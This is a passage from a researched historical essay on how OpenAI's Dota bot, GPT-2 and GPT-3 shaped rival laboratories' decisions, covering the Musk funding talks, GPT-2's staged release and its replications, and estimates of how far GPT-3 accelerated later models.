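On 21 July, the day after China's State Council released its AI plan, Musk forwarded a New York Times report about the plan to Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this was "[m]aybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit research laboratory until the end of 2017, then become a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018 and a government project at some later date.

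The links from AlphaGo to the Chinese plan, and from the plan to a change of mind at DeepMind's competitor OpenAI, are both weak. AlphaGo was at most one of several influences on the plan. Musk called the plan "another" reason, which implies that he already had some, and he feared theft, which doesn't depend on a national strategy. The plan also can't have led to the Dota match, because Musk and Brockman had decided eight days earlier to announce the bot at the tournament.

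After the match the founders negotiated for about six weeks, but the talks failed. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control, and on 15 September his staff registered a company for the purpose. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever told him they feared he would end up with absolute power over AGI, and Musk declared the discussions over. In the short run the "triggering event" cost OpenAI money, as Musk had already stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million in August. He left the board within six months, according to TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, though he kept paying for office space until 2020. OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until March 2019, without him.

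### Google, salaries and the cost of computing

OpenAI's founders would probably have taken most of these steps without any public demonstrations by DeepMind or OpenAI. Altman wanted a competitor to Google in May 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten any professional. By that December, the two laboratories were bidding for the same few dozen researchers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, much of Musk's testimony concerned the search for enough money to compete with Google and other for-profit companies. OpenAI would have had that problem even if nobody had ever demonstrated an AI system in public.

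The need for computing power is harder to separate from Dota, because OpenAI says it realised it would need billions of dollars while working on the game in early 2017. But its staff learned this from their own experiments, months before the public saw the bot, and from other laboratories' papers. When Sutskever argued for more hardware in July, he cited Google research that used a hundred times the usual amount of computing to design a neural network, and a Facebook paper on training one network across 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. These ordinary technical publications seem to have influenced OpenAI's spending plans more directly than AlphaGo did.

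The match most plausibly affected the timing of serious talks about a for-profit company. Those talks were likely within weeks or a few months anyway, because Musk had mentioned a "tentative game plan" on 21 July and wanted to discuss it that weekend. Success in front of a large audience gave him an occasion to insist on holding them the next day. It may also have raised the founders' opinion of what they were bargaining over.

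The Dota 2 demonstration did not change Musk's opinion of OpenAI's chances for long. On 31 January 2018, after Karpathy sent him a chart showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a major conference, more than any other institution, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman's reply that evening shows how much he had come to rely on demonstrations. He named only two "major demonstrations of working systems" from the past five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo that also learned chess) and OpenAI's Dota bot, and argued that OpenAI compared well by this measure. He also listed public demonstrations, along with algorithm development and safety, as the work of the software team he wanted to build over the next three years.

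By April, OpenAI's bots were improving quickly at the five-player game. Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, this progress was apparently making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

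## GPT-2 and the attempts to replicate it, 2019

OpenAI had kept its Dota code private, partly to protect a lead over DeepMind. When it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it again withheld the best version, but this time it publicized the decision and gave the danger of misuse as its reason. Within about seven months, a university team, an undergraduate, two graduate students and two companies had each built something similar. Shevlane interviewed several of these people, along with OpenAI staff, for a doctoral thesis at Oxford, so their motives are much better documented than those of any government after AlphaGo.

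### What GPT-2 could do and what OpenAI kept back

GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text, and a user could generate whole passages by repeatedly adding a predicted word to the text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages, which OpenAI found by following links that Reddit users had rated well.

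GPT-2 could do things OpenAI hadn't specifically trained it to do, such as answer questions about a passage. VentureBeat, whose reporter tried the model before the public could, wrote that it set records on seven of eight standard tests. But people mostly noticed the prose. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued the story with a biologist, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who had stumbled on their valley. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI said about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable on topics familiar to the model.

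OpenAI published a paper, a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of three larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI didn't mention a race among AI developers. It quoted its Charter's prediction that it would publish less, and mentioned slowing AI down only when it said that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing the whole field.

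OpenAI's staff had other reasons for withholding the full GPT-2 model. A senior staff member, interviewed anonymously by Shevlane, remembered generating fake stories about Theresa May and Brexit while in an airport and being startled by how good they were. But the same person also called the decision symbolic, arguing that if laboratories didn't start changing their publishing habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, they wouldn't be ready when it mattered.

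Google also had some influence on the announcement. On 29 January, its researchers published a blog post about a related system, Transformer-XL, which listed writing realistic long articles among the system's exciting uses. The OpenAI staff member took this as a sign that others would soon start talking about machine-written text, and wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first.

In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", meaning it would publish the larger versions one at a time and watch how people used each before deciding on the next. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. Four university groups got early access to study misuse, bias and ways of detecting machine-written text.

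OpenAI admitted from the start that others could reproduce GPT-2, and five projects tried to. OpenAI hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

| Project | Announced in 2019 | Parameters | Computing power | What anyone could download at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover (University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI) | Late May | 1.5 billion | About $25,000, on Google's chips | Training code and smaller versions |
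| Connor Leahy's copy | 6 June | 1.5 billion | About $43,000, donated by Google | Not the large model |
| OpenGPT-2 (two Brown University students) | 22 August | 1.5 billion | About $500,000, donated by Google | The weights |
| Megatron (NVIDIA) | August | 8.3 billion | NVIDIA's chips | Training code |
| CTRL (Salesforce) | September | 1.6 billion | Google's chips | The weights |

### Grover and the argument for releasing generators

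In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) described Grover, a model specialised in news with the same architecture as GPT-2. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of articles labelled with their headlines, dates, authors and websites, so a user could supply a headline and get a matching story. Training took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Collecting the data cost $10,000.

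When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a professor at New York University predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce it in a month or two. A team built Grover in about two months, so the prediction was roughly right about the amount of work. But the team didn't start until April, and no one published a comparable system until more than three months after the announcement.

The Grover team built its own model partly because it couldn't study OpenAI's. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered the group a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld versions, without the weights or any control over how the model chose words. The group decided it couldn't do useful research that way. It also credited OpenAI with drawing attention to machine-written disinformation, so OpenAI's warning had suggested the topic of the team's research.

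In tests by Zellers and colleagues, people rated propaganda 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness after Grover had rewritten it, compared with 2.19 for the human originals. Grover could also tell its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. The team concluded that keeping generators private would leave people with little defence against anyone who built one in secret.

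OpenAI was less hopeful about detection. It argued in August that a practical detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. It said existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s, and that in its own research accuracy fell further when someone adapted the generator. A detector that is right 92% of the time would wrongly flag many genuine posts on a platform that checks millions of them a day.

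Zellers would have been happy to publish everything, but some colleagues thought the largest generator was dangerous. The team settled on sending it to researchers who requested it by email, and Zellers checked their identities by searching for their names on Google. In September the team released the model to everyone, noting that similar ones were already public.

### The student who changed his mind

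Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who later helped found EleutherAI, announced on 6 June that he had replicated the largest GPT-2. He planned to publish his version unless someone persuaded him not to. He had spent about 200 hours on the work during a university vacation, and told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was about 80% of what he needed.

He lacked computing power. Google was lending him TPUs through a free programme for researchers, but they had too little memory for a model of this size, and he had more or less given up. Then the programme's staff wrote to ask what he thought of the hardware. When he told them what he was trying to build, they offered him a much larger system.

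Leahy's copy was much weaker than GPT-2. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but hadn't given the model enough data. Even so, Leahy had come close to replicating GPT-2 on his own, as an undergraduate who had never used this type of model or chip.

Leahy called himself a "curious hacker" and had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He said that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, something magical and scary, by withholding it, and that this made copying it cool. He suspected that the secrecy put off people with established careers and attracted people like him.

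Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his post, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its policy director. Clark told him more about how people might misuse the model, with examples from Russia's disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards, but still planned to publish.

A researcher from MIRI, an institute that had made its own research private by default the year before, persuaded Leahy with a different argument. The researcher conceded that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, because a program that produces babbling text matters little compared with the far more powerful systems that may come later, but argued that the release would set a bad example. Developers of those later systems may need time to make them safe, and they are more likely to take it if nobody punishes them for being slow. GPT-2 was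 an early chance to establish that norm, and Leahy was about to become known as the first person to break it. Leahy agreed at once and announced on 13 June that he would not release the model (Leahy, 2019).

Leahy kept his copy private because of the worry about racing, which OpenAI had left out of its announcement. The MIRI argument doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, so it isn't refuted by the most common objection to OpenAI's decision, that the model was harmless. Its weakness is that warnings about harmless systems can make people ignore later warnings. In 2020, an AI researcher made a similar complaint about colleagues who brought up human-level AI after every breakthrough, comparing it to crying wolf.

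### Donated computers and the competition over chips

On 20 August OpenAI said nobody had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published the weights of OpenGPT-2, their copy of the model. It predicted text slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than OpenAI's second-largest version. Like the Grover team, they had wanted to study GPT-2 and couldn't get it from OpenAI. They also wanted researchers to have an open model for comparison, and argued that an attacker could copy GPT-2 as easily as they had.

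Some readers found that last argument hard to accept from people who had used half a million dollars' worth of donated computing. The students soon deleted the figure from their post because they thought it misleading, since they had trained ten models and the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000. Researchers at Salesforce put the cost of training GPT-2 itself at $250,000. Most companies could have afforded either sum. The difference mattered for a student, but Google's donations meant these students didn't have to pay it.

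Gokaslan saw the donations as a way for Google to promote its chips over NVIDIA's. For a while, a model of GPT-2's size was much easier to train on TPUs. Programmers have to adapt a large model's code to a particular type of chip, so anyone who built on that code would find it easiest to rent the same type. But Google didn't want newspapers to report that it was handing out dangerous computing power. After the fuss over Leahy, its staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

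NVIDIA answered that same month with Megatron, a GPT-2-style model with more than five times as many parameters, and published the code. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes the method, which divides the training of one model among many processors working in parallel. NVIDIA's head of research has said that part of his organisation exists to create demand for the company's chips by developing software that needs them. Gokaslan thought that with this code and enough money a high-school student could train such a model. Several later teams used the code, and it probably helped other developers more than another set of GPT-2 weights would have, since it let them build models larger than any they could download.

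In September, Salesforce released CTRL with its weights. According to *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021), the model had 1.63 billion parameters and learned from 140 gigabytes of text. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be of much use to propagandists. Salesforce's researchers addressed this by putting a "control code" at the start of each training text to indicate its source or style. A user could then ask for text in the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum, for instance. *CTRL* (2019) explains that the model learned *p*(*x*|*c*), the probability of a text *x* given the code *c*, whereas an ordinary language model learns *p*(*x*), the probability of the text alone.

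Salesforce's researchers argued for the release by saying that other scientists needed the model to check results and develop defences, and that scientists were badly placed to regulate themselves. Before publishing, they consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups. Its staff supplied a list of questions to consider but didn't recommend releasing the model. Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

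### How far secrecy made GPT-2 more attractive

Of the five projects, only Leahy's supports the claim that mystery itself attracted imitators, and his model stayed private. Grover and OpenGPT-2 are evidence of a more ordinary effect, since both teams wanted to do research on GPT-2 and OpenAI didn't give them what they needed. OpenAI might have prevented some of this copying by offering outside researchers better access, without publishing anything. Nothing in Shevlane's account suggests that secrecy prompted Megatron or CTRL, and NVIDIA had its own reason to build Megatron, which was to sell processors.

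Replicating GPT-2 also required computers, which OpenAI's secrecy couldn't provide. Leahy would have stopped without Google's offer, and the Brown students depended on Google as well. Google benefited from GPT-2's fame, which Gokaslan said made the model "really good marketing" for TPUs. Google may not have cared whether that fame came from the quality of the text or from OpenAI's refusal to release the model.

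There is also evidence that the publicity drew the kind of attention OpenAI feared. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reported that OpenAI had monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and had found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI attributed their interest to the media coverage. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, however, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. This is a clear example of Bostrom's attention hazard, though it apparently led to no misuse.

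OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld its weights on the same day, so the effects of the two decisions are hard to separate. If it had published the weights in February, everyone would have had the model at once, and fewer people would have needed to build a copy. Withholding them delayed access but gave several teams a reason to learn how to train such models and, in Grover's case, to publish their training code. If OpenAI had said nothing, rivals would have had to discover for themselves how much they could gain by making GPT larger. Instead, they learned this from the paper and the samples, even without the weights.

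It is uncertain how long other laboratories would have taken to make the discovery. Google was already advertising long machine-written articles in January. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that before the announcement OpenAI didn't know whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems. Even afterwards, it was largely unable to find out how far replication attempts had got.

### Companies that held their models back

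Several companies followed OpenAI's lead in withholding models. Hugging Face, which made conversational software and strongly supported open-source AI, trained its own version of GPT-2 and said in May that it wouldn't release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 published only a version the same size as those already available. NVIDIA did not release Megatron's weights. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to study machine-written text and did not publish it either.

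Few of them seem to have acted out of fear of GPT-2. AI21 thought OpenAI was overestimating the risk of fake news but deferred to colleagues who had thought hard about it. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to publish first after borrowing so much from OpenAI, which would probably release the model soon anyway. The senior OpenAI staff member believed NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity.

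Shevlane argues that companies found it easier to hold back because their managers can block a publication and they employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff who worry about what gets published. Universities rarely have such control over their researchers. This explanation fits the Brown students, but Salesforce, a large company, published anyway.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. The lower figure probably reflects Grover, whose largest version almost anyone with a plausible name could get by email from late May. OpenGPT-2, the first such model that people could download without asking, came out a little over six months after the announcement.

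The effect of the delay is unclear. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay had helped or that there had never been much danger. In a survey at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, which suggested that the final release was a small step. OpenAI said it was releasing the full model to complete its original plan as a test case, although the senior staff member admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

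None of this slowed the training of larger models. Six months after OpenAI's announcement, NVIDIA had a model with 8.3 billion parameters, and in February 2020 Microsoft announced one with 17 billion. According to the OpenAI staff member, Microsoft also kept its weights private because of the risks of generated text. Both companies copied OpenAI's caution about release while building larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI had asked only for that caution, since its stated concern was misuse.

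### The charge that the warning was publicity

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. They were annoyed that journalists had been able to try GPT-2 before other scientists could, and one accused OpenAI on Twitter of using the media to "hype up" its model. Another joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a test of Wikipedia articles by 0.8 points, which was one of the smallest gains OpenAI reported. On a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, the same kind of score had fallen from 99 to 8.6, where lower is better. Still, the critics had a point about the method, which was the familiar one on a larger scale.

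OpenAI also stood to gain from attention. It set up its for-profit arm the following month and was looking for investors. It ended the announcement by inviting readers who were excited about language models to apply for a job.

The OpenAI staff whom Shevlane interviewed also said that OpenAI had addressed the public because AI researchers couldn't deal with misuse by themselves, and a warning meant only for researchers would have missed many of the people who needed it. In the announcement, OpenAI had urged governments to monitor the spread of AI and readers to be more sceptical of what they found online. The senior staff member said that they had expected a bad reaction and had not been "naive" about it. OpenAI had also been more tentative than the coverage suggested. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Stronger wording was still appearing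 in November, in the title of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

Shevlane points out that AI researchers earn credit for creating powerful new capabilities, so a laboratory that calls its own system dangerous will sound boastful even if it doesn't mean to. The critics' anger is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. The nine months of follow-up research make it unlikely that the warning was only a publicity stunt, but the journalists' early access and the job advertisement suggest that OpenAI didn't mind the attention. It may well have wanted both to warn people and to impress them.

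The publicity around GPT-2 encouraged rivals, but it also gave them a reason to be cautious. The senior staff member told Shevlane that OpenAI's loud warnings about possible harms had changed how the press covered AI, and that companies now had to consider the risk of bad headlines when they released a model. If that is right, the attention that drew Leahy to GPT-2 also helped persuade NVIDIA to keep its weights private.

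## GPT-3 and the large language models that followed, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 much more quietly than GPT-2. In May 2020 the researchers who built it posted a paper online and announced it on Twitter, but OpenAI did not write about it on its blog. GPT-3 was famous by late July anyway, and over the next two years companies in five countries published similar language models. Shevlane asked OpenAI staff how they had decided what to publish, and Cottier traced the models that followed. Because of their work, there is more evidence about GPT-3's effect on rival laboratories than about AlphaGo's, though much of it consists of estimates.

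### What GPT-3 showed

GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, but OpenAI gave it over 100 times as many parameters (175 billion) and trained it on about 50 times as much text, using over 100 times as much compute.

Before GPT-3, researchers normally took a language model already trained on a large body of text and trained it again on thousands of examples of one task. With GPT-3, a user could instead put a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. To get a French translation, the user could write "sea otter" with its French equivalent, then "cheese", and GPT-3 was supposed to continue with "fromage". Its weights stayed the same, so it had to infer the task from the prompt alone. OpenAI called this few-shot learning.

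GPT-3's results were uneven. On some trivia tests it beat models trained specifically for trivia, according to Shevlane, and it correctly answered 83% of common-sense questions about the physical world, more than any earlier model. Its reading comprehension scores ranged from 36% to 85% depending on the test, and specialised models generally did better.

The gains from scale probably mattered more than any of these scores to a rival deciding what to build. In January 2020 OpenAI had published "scaling laws", measurements of how a language model's errors fall as its developers add parameters, data and compute. In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI reported that much larger models were also much better at picking up tasks from a few examples. A company that read both papers could form a fair idea of how much its models would improve if it spent more on them.

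Some researchers thought the GPT-3 paper was riskier than the model, because OpenAI could refuse someone access to the model but could not take back the lesson that scaling worked. Bostrom would have called this lesson an idea hazard. Connor Leahy, the student who had decided not to release a copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane that researchers used to consider scaling "a very silly thing to do". Leahy thought this prejudice had usefully slowed AI down, and that OpenAI had "torched all of that". He called this potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done, and cited the saying that the only secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible.

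Leahy probably exaggerated how unpopular scaling had been, since NVIDIA and Microsoft had already trained models much larger than GPT-2. But GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier model of its type, and nobody had shown that such a large increase would be worthwhile.

An OpenAI staff member told Shevlane that, before publishing, the staff had considered whether papers on scaling would make companies and governments more likely to invest in large amounts of compute, "accelerating racing", and whether people would come to expect advanced AI sooner. An argument for publishing was that developers who could predict a model's performance would be working more scientifically, which might help safety. The staff member said such arguments were hard to settle in the abstract, and added that researchers have a career interest in publishing such papers.

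### A dull paper and a popular product

OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper, partly because of these worries. A staff member told Shevlane that the model had existed "for a long time" before the paper came out and that waiting was one thing OpenAI could do about the risks of AGI. But the staff member doubted that the delay achieved much, saying "it's months, it doesn't really count." The wait was also tense because another laboratory might publish first.

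Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper. He allowed three months for testing the model and writing up the results, which leaves a deliberate delay of about four months. That delay would not have slowed laboratories already convinced that scaling worked, but it would have held up any rivals waiting for somebody to show it by about as long. Four months is not trivial, given that Cottier thinks GPT-3 itself moved the leaders forward by six months.

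OpenAI also tried to make the paper unexciting. The staff member described the aim as "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis from several disciplines. The paper discussed GPT-3's weaknesses at length and gave little prominence to samples of the model's writing, which were the easiest way for a lay reader to see what it could do.

Meanwhile, other people at OpenAI were turning GPT-3 into a product. The API began around January 2020 as an internal tool, because researchers had learned more about their large models when more colleagues tried them. Soon some of them thought it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and the staff member said OpenAI had "a slight incentive to try and make some money". The people working on the product needed publicity to attract customers, which conflicted with what the other part of OpenAI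 wanted.

OpenAI opened the API to its first outside users in June. Attention surged in mid-July, when some of them began posting what GPT-3 had written. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. The rate rose from almost none at the start of that period to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the same week. The most popular tweets showed GPT-3 writing software that worked.

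Almost two months had passed since the paper, so this is close to a pure case of Bostrom's attention hazard. The paper's dullness may have kept the public from noticing for a few weeks, but it can't have slowed DeepMind or Google much, because their researchers read such papers as part of their job.

### Nine models in two years

In a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier called a language model "GPT-3-like" if it was dense (used all its parameters for every word), learned by predicting text, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Cottier identified nine such models built before Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022.

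| Model | Developer | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | August 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | October 2021 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021, a year after training |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory (China) | December 2021 |
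| LaMDA-PT | Google | January 2022 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 |

Each of these models differed from GPT-3. Gopher and PaLM were larger, with 280 billion and 540 billion parameters, AI21 gave its model a larger vocabulary, and DeepMind designed Chinchilla to perform better with the same amount of compute. Cottier suggests that developers who could have replicated GPT-3 preferred to build something a little different, because a new result gets more attention than a copy and is easier to publish.

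Their developers also kept the weights of all nine models from wide release. Like OpenAI, AI21 sold access through an API, and it set similar rules on what customers could do. Shevlane noticed that the company's name in AI21's terms of use often linked to OpenAI's Charter by mistake.

Apart from Gopher, the earliest of these models became public a year after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimated that a year is more than enough time to develop one, and inferred that most of the projects probably started after GPT-3 came out. That seems right, but it doesn't show that they started because of GPT-3, since computing was getting cheaper and language models were improving anyway.

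Compute was the main obstacle for most developers. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI used $49 million of compute to develop GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million. In a typical project of this kind, compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries (64% to 98%).

A larger budget could partly make up for less skill. Cottier estimated that a developer with about $10 million for compute could afford mistakes and would need only about four people with a combined two years' experience of large language models. With about $2 million, it would need staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. These rough figures help to explain why no university or volunteer group working alone appears in the table. Google and DeepMind had lacked only conviction and did not face this obstacle.

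### What Korean and Chinese developers were trying to build

Only about 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English, which gave Naver and the Chinese companies a reason to build their own models that had little to do with beating OpenAI. The title of Naver's paper describes HyperCLOVA as "Korean Generative Pretrained Transformers", using the words that "GPT" stands for. Huawei's researchers published a model called PanGu-alpha in April 2021, and the title of their paper likewise calls it a Chinese language model.

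These titles are evidence of what the researchers set out to make, and they suggest that Naver, at least, modeled its work on GPT-3. They are much weaker evidence of why the companies paid for the work. A large internet company in Seoul would have wanted a good Korean language model sooner or later, and GPT-3 may have mainly affected when it was built and how large it was.

GPT-3 seems to have attracted unusual interest in both China and South Korea. In 2020 it accounted for a larger share of Google searches in China than in any other country. South Korea came second, with a share about a third as large as China's, and the United States came seventeenth. The Chinese figure deserves little weight, because few people in China use Google and those who do are probably not typical. The South Korean figure is more interesting because a South Korean company, Naver, was the first anywhere to announce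 a comparable model, but searches by the public don't show what Naver's managers were thinking.

PanGu-alpha illustrates that training such a model was much harder than announcing its size. It has up to 200 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but it performed clearly worse and doesn't count as GPT-3-like by Cottier's definition. Huawei and its partners had apparently not trained it for long enough. Cottier thought it about equally likely that they had run out of time, run out of money or met a technical problem they couldn't fix.

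Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Chinese government sponsors, supported both PanGu-alpha and ERNIE 3.0 Titan. This is similar to what OpenAI's staff had feared, that a government would put large amounts of compute into scaling. However, China's government had made AI a national priority three years before GPT-3, so some of this support would very likely have gone to some kind of large AI project anyway.

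### How far GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up work on scaling language models at both laboratories by six months (90% interval 1 to 18 months). This estimate rests partly on comments from three people who had worked on such models. One was Geoffrey Irving, who recalled an organisational push at DeepMind for work already under way. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory, whom Cottier doesn't name, thought GPT-3 had "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". This researcher said that several groups were already training larger models every few months, with better and better results, but that not everybody saw scale as the main ingredient.

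Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, was sure that somebody else would eventually have reached the same scale but wouldn't guess when. She said laboratories like Google had the resources even before OpenAI did, but she didn't know whether they would have made it a priority.

All three accounts describe a field that was heading towards larger models, and the two that comment on GPT-3's effect agree that it made rivals move sooner. They disagree about how much sooner, or leave it open, and none of the three had information from all the laboratories. The range of 1 to 18 months is therefore more informative than the central figure of six. It covers everything from almost no effect on DeepMind and Google to a change in the course of the field.

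Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws, it would have taken six months, with the same interval, for someone else to discover either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities. He says he based this estimate on the other one, so the two don't confirm each other.

He also considered the possibility that a rival had a similar model nearly ready in May 2020 and held it back to avoid looking like an imitator. He thought this less than 50% likely, partly because no relevant paper appeared in the next six months. But DeepMind did not disclose Gopher for a year, so the lack of a paper is poor evidence that no rival had a similar model.

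It is also unclear what about GPT-3 sped up later models. Cottier ranks publicity first among the causes, but he is "very uncertain" whether it strongly influenced the decisions of any particular leading laboratory, and he couldn't separate its effect from that of the paper or of advance knowledge.

Cottier defines hype as a combination of how much attention something gets and how promising people believe it to be, which makes the ranking and the uncertainty easier to reconcile. A researcher at Google could have come to believe in scaling by reading the paper in May, without seeing any tweets about it. If most of the effect came through such readers, OpenAI could not have avoided it by seeking less publicity. It would have had to publish later or leave out the results.

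### Whether GPT-3 came early

Part of the case for acceleration is that GPT-3 came as a surprise. Cottier tried to measure the surprise by estimating when experts, just before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, would have expected a model like it. He took a weighted average of three estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Expected date | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Weight | Contribution (months) |
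|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Trend for language models, allowing for an unusually large one | July 2020 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The unnamed researcher's remark | May 2021 | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Weighted average | April 2021 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 10.9 |

The figure of 25 months comes from extending past trends in the compute used for notable AI systems to GPT-3's level. But these trends mostly describe the average notable system, while GPT-3 was one of the most expensive ever. The figure of two months allows for this by using the date at which the trend line reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute, since language models with about ten times the trend line's training compute were fairly common. Cottier thought this estimate was closer to what he wanted to know and gave it the most weight.

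Even so, the average trend accounts for more than two-thirds of the final estimate. Without it, and with the other two weights kept in the same proportion, GPT-3 would be estimated to have come only about five months early.

Cottier gave the average a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. Each of the three estimates has a margin of 10 months either way. If their errors are independent, the combined margin is

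√[(0.3 × 10)² + (0.5 × 10)² + (0.2 × 10)²] ≈ 6.2 months,

which reproduces his interval. But the errors aren't independent, because two of the estimates use the same data on compute, and Cottier acknowledged that the true interval should probably be wider. If all three were wrong in the same direction, it would run from about 1 to 21 months.

Cottier's dates are also inconsistent. Five to 17 months after May 2020 is October 2020 to October 2021, but his closing range ends in October 2022, 29 months after May 2020. He probably meant 2021.

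A more serious difficulty is that a model can arrive early without speeding up rivals. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in May 2020 and told nobody, the model would have been just as far ahead of the trend, but no rival would have moved any faster. A model that arrives on schedule can still speed up a laboratory that had been sceptical. Cottier thinks GPT-3 was early mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend more on compute than others were. That is a claim about OpenAI's decisions, whereas acceleration depends on what rivals would have done without GPT-3.

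To estimate how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind, we can assume that DeepMind would otherwise have reached GPT-3's level in April 2021, when the field as a whole was due to. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, so GPT-3 would have sped it up by about four months. Using the ends of Cottier's interval instead gives a range from no acceleration to about ten months. This is compatible with his estimate of six months, but the assumption is doubtful because DeepMind had already started scaling up and might have been ahead of the field without GPT-3.

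The estimate of the surprise also isn't fully independent evidence. The unnamed researcher had said that GPT-3 moved other laboratories forward by about a year, and Cottier converted this into an expected date for GPT-3. He then used GPT-3's early arrival as a reason to believe that it had sped up other laboratories. This circularity has little effect on the total because the remark has a weight of only 0.2, but it is another reason to treat the 11 months as rough.

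### EleutherAI and the case for an open GPT-3

In July 2020, as excitement about GPT-3 was peaking, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a group on the chat service Discord for people who wanted to replicate the model in the open. The group became known as EleutherAI, and at the end of that year it published the Pile, a large collection of training text. OpenAI had meanwhile licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft. According to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, EleutherAI hoped to publish the code and weights of a similar model as early as August 2021.

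EleutherAI did not get that far. Google lent the group chips through the same programme that had supplied the copies of GPT-2, but not nearly enough for a model of GPT-3's size. By December 2020 the members were ready to give up on building one. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered them a deal. EleutherAI would work out what hardware such training needed, CoreWeave would buy it, and the group could train a model for free and give it away.

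A worldwide chip shortage then delayed CoreWeave's orders for months. EleutherAI published a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. The larger model was then the largest language model anyone could freely download, though it was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI recalled in a retrospective that it was tied for sixth largest by the end of the year.

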